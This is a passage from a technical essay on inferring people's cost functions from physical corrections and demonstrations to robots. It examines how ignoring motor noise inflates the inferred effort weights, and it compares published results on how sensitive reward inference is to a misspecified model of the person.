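A person may also push because of something for which the robot has no weight. If they want the cup upright and the robot knows only about height, any change in height during the push will look like a wish. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, addressed this problem, and they developed their solution further in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). The robot computes a confidence,

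β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)],

where u is the push, u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the assumed cost of pushing. Suppose only the downward part of a push changes the height. If someone pushes with 3 units of force downwards and 1 sideways, the difference in brackets is 10 − 9 = 1. With 4 units sideways it is 25 − 9 = 16, and the confidence is 16 times lower. The robot then estimates how likely it is that its features explain the push, and shrinks the change in the weights accordingly.

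In a study with 12 people, this robot ended up closer to the desired movement than one with fixed confidence when people pushed it for a reason its features didn't cover (p = 0.001). When its features covered the reason, the two robots did equally well. People also noticed less unintended learning with this robot.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise, and that it can't tell whether it has the wrong features or the wrong model of the person. Mistaking noise for a missing feature matters more for someone with unsteady hands. A tremor adds wasted force to a push, so the robot would probably learn more slowly from that person, however clear their wishes were.

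*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) assumes only that people prefer the corrected movement to the one it replaced, not that it is the best movement they can imagine. The method also uses the timing of each correction, assuming that the robot's movement was getting worse until the person stepped in. In a test on 876 corrections by 120 people, combining these assumptions worked well for inferring the goal and predicting when someone would intervene, even for people who were not in the training data.

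This should suit noisy people better, since a correction can be an improvement overall despite a wobble. The version that compares the two movements at 30 matching points inferred goals much better than the one that compares them as wholes. However, it assumes that the corrected movement is better at every point, so a wobble at one of those points still counts as something the person wanted. The learned values have not yet been used to control a robot, so it's too early to say whether people would have less to undo.

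### A steady robot with an unsteady person's caution

Robots can also learn by watching people do a job and then do it with their own motors. In the running example, leaving out motor noise of 30 per cent raised the inferred effort weight from 0.111 to 0.201. A robot with perfectly accurate motors that minimises the inferred cost will have the noisy person's gain of 0.833, although 0.9 would be best for it. From a distance of 1 centimetre, the true cost of a correction with gain L is

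(1 − L)² + L²/9,

which is 0.100 at a gain of 0.9 and 0.105 at 0.833. The effort weight is 81 per cent too high, but the movement costs only 5 per cent more.

The loss is this small because a smooth cost is flat at its minimum. Completing the square gives an extra cost of

(q + r)(L − 0.9)².

The gain is off by 0.067, and the square of that error is only 0.0045. The loss is second order in this error, so halving the error would quarter the loss.

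This protection weakens as accuracy becomes more important, because the cost then rises more steeply on either side of the minimum. The inferred effort weight also depends on the stakes at which the robot learned it. The table shows how much the cost of the robot's movement exceeds the minimum.

| Stakes when learning (q) | Stakes when acting (q) | Inferred effort weight | Robot's gain | Best gain | Extra cost |
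|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.201 | 0.332 | 0.474 | 8% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.201 | 0.833 | 0.900 | 5% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.201 | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.011 | 0.908 | 0.989 | 60% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.011 | 0.497 | 0.900 | 180% |

An effort weight learned at ordinary stakes adds at most about 9 per cent to the cost, whatever the stakes when the robot acts. A weight learned from people doing delicate work can do more harm. A robot that learns from someone soldering a circuit board, and then clears the table with the same effort weight, covers only half the distance it should at each step.

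Flatness also doesn't help when the robot has to choose between separate options. Suppose that carrying coffee around a laptop instead of over it takes one extra command of 9 centimetres, and that avoiding the laptop is worth 15 to its owner. The detour's true cost is 81/9, or 9, but the inflated weight makes it appear to be 16.3. The robot therefore carries the coffee over the laptop, which leaves the owner worse off by 6. The error changes the decision only if avoiding the laptop is worth between 9 and 16.3, so the robot will still get many such choices right.

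The full error matters when someone reads the weight as a fact about the person. A therapist who learns that a patient's effort weight is 0.201 has a number that is 81 per cent too high, even though a robot could act on it almost without loss. Skalse and Abate draw the same distinction for inverse reinforcement learning in general, where wrong preferences are tolerable if they help to imitate a behaviour but not if the goal is to understand a person's motives.

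### Whose noise to plan for

I think a machine should use the person's weights together with the noise of whoever or whatever carries out the movement. The weights describe what matters to the person, but the noise affects a command only after it is issued. If the executor's noise is c, the best gain is q/(q + r + qc²), where r has its true value of 0.111.

For the steady robot, c is zero and the gain is 0.9. A cheap robot with noise of 50 per cent should use a gain of 0.735. If it planned as though its motors were accurate, its expected cost would be 14 per cent above the minimum. If it copied the person's gain of 0.833, its expected cost would be only 5 per cent above the minimum, so the inherited caution helps here, but only by luck. A robot exactly as noisy as the person counts the noise twice if it plans for its own noise and also uses the inflated effort weight, and its gain falls to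 0.775.

When a robot predicts a person's reach to get out of the way, the prediction should use the person's noise, because the person executes the movement. If the robot steadies a tool in the person's hand, the relevant noise is what remains after both have acted. In all these cases the analyst has to estimate the noise separately from the effort weight, because the total of 0.201 can't be adapted to a different body.

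Effort raises a similar question, which the running example obscures by giving the robot the same r as the person. A person's effort weight presumably reflects muscle fatigue, which motors don't have. A robot's effort uses electricity, causes wear, and perhaps makes people uncomfortable about having a strong machine nearby. People's reaches provide little information about any of these effects, so the designer may need to replace the effort weight as well as the noise.

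### Someone who wants the caution anyway

If the steady robot uses a gain of 0.9 and the person asks it to hold back, this looks like a counterexample, because the person wants the caution that the proposal removes.

People who want a robot to move cautiously may be assuming that it is as unsteady as they are. That belief about noise might change after they watch the robot hit its target a few dozen times. But they may know that the robot is accurate and still dislike a machine making large, quick movements near their face. Their caution is then a real preference, and the robot should respect it. The cost function should include it as a weight on the robot's movements, and that weight should stay the same if the motors improve.

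Caution caused by noise increases with the importance of hitting the target, but a dislike of sudden movements near one's face need not depend on the target. A robot that models this dislike as an effect of noise will be too cautious in delicate tasks and not cautious enough in ordinary ones.

The proposal is limited in this case because the person's own reaches contain no evidence about how they want a robot to move. A robot that removes the caution may therefore remove something they would have asked for. If they want the robot to move as though the effort weight were 0.201, a gain of 0.9 raises the cost 3 per cent above its minimum, while keeping caution they don't want raises it 5 per cent. These increases are too close to settle which mistake to risk. Where an overshoot could hurt someone, it seems right to start with the lower gain, show the person both, and let them choose.

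### How far a wrong model can distort the inferred cost

A model of human behaviour can get many things wrong, including motor noise. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves two general results about how much such errors matter, one pessimistic and one optimistic.

The pessimistic theorem applies to any set of recorded continuous actions. No matter how closely the analyst's model must match the person's true behaviour, one can construct a person for whom the inferred weights are badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate sets of weights. The construction changes the person's probabilities only in tiny regions around the recorded actions. Motor noise spreads actions out smoothly, so it is unlikely to produce such localized changes.

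The optimistic theorem limits the expected squared error in the weights to

(2/κ) × the divergence between the true and assumed behaviour.

Here κ measures how sharply the probability of an action curves as the weights change. The theorem requires κ to be positive and assumes that a single set of weights fits best. The bound is on the squared error, so reducing the divergence to a quarter only halves the bound on the error itself. If different weights produce nearly the same movement, as weights on velocity and jerk did in a simulated reach, κ is close to zero and the bound is very loose.

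Their test closest to motor noise used a grid on which the agent moved in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. The simulated demonstrator underestimated this risk, but the analyst assumed the demonstrator knew the true risk. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the underestimate. The reward for reaching the goal was the only unknown, so the test could not show error from the noise spreading from one weight to another.

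Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic, concluding that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. They object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between rewards, which can be misleading. For example, multiplying all the weights by ten gives a large distance but identical movements. Two rewards can also be very close yet rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate's own measure is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. They also criticise the condition on κ because nobody has established how often it holds.

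The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Skalse and Abate again consider the worst case, while the optimistic theorem covers models that are well behaved in a particular sense. In the running example, the error qc² grows smoothly with the noise.

An imperfect model of noise may therefore be much better than none. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that modelling the right kind of irrationality, such as short-sightedness, often helped a great deal even with the wrong parameter, whereas wrongly assuming that people were merely noisy made the inferred rewards far worse. In the running example, if the analyst assumes motor noise of ĉ when the true value is c, the error in the effort weight is q(c² − ĉ²), which is smaller than the error from ignoring noise as long as ĉ is less than √2 times c. With true noise of 30 per cent, any assumption up to 42 per cent is better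 than ignoring the noise, and any higher assumption is worse.
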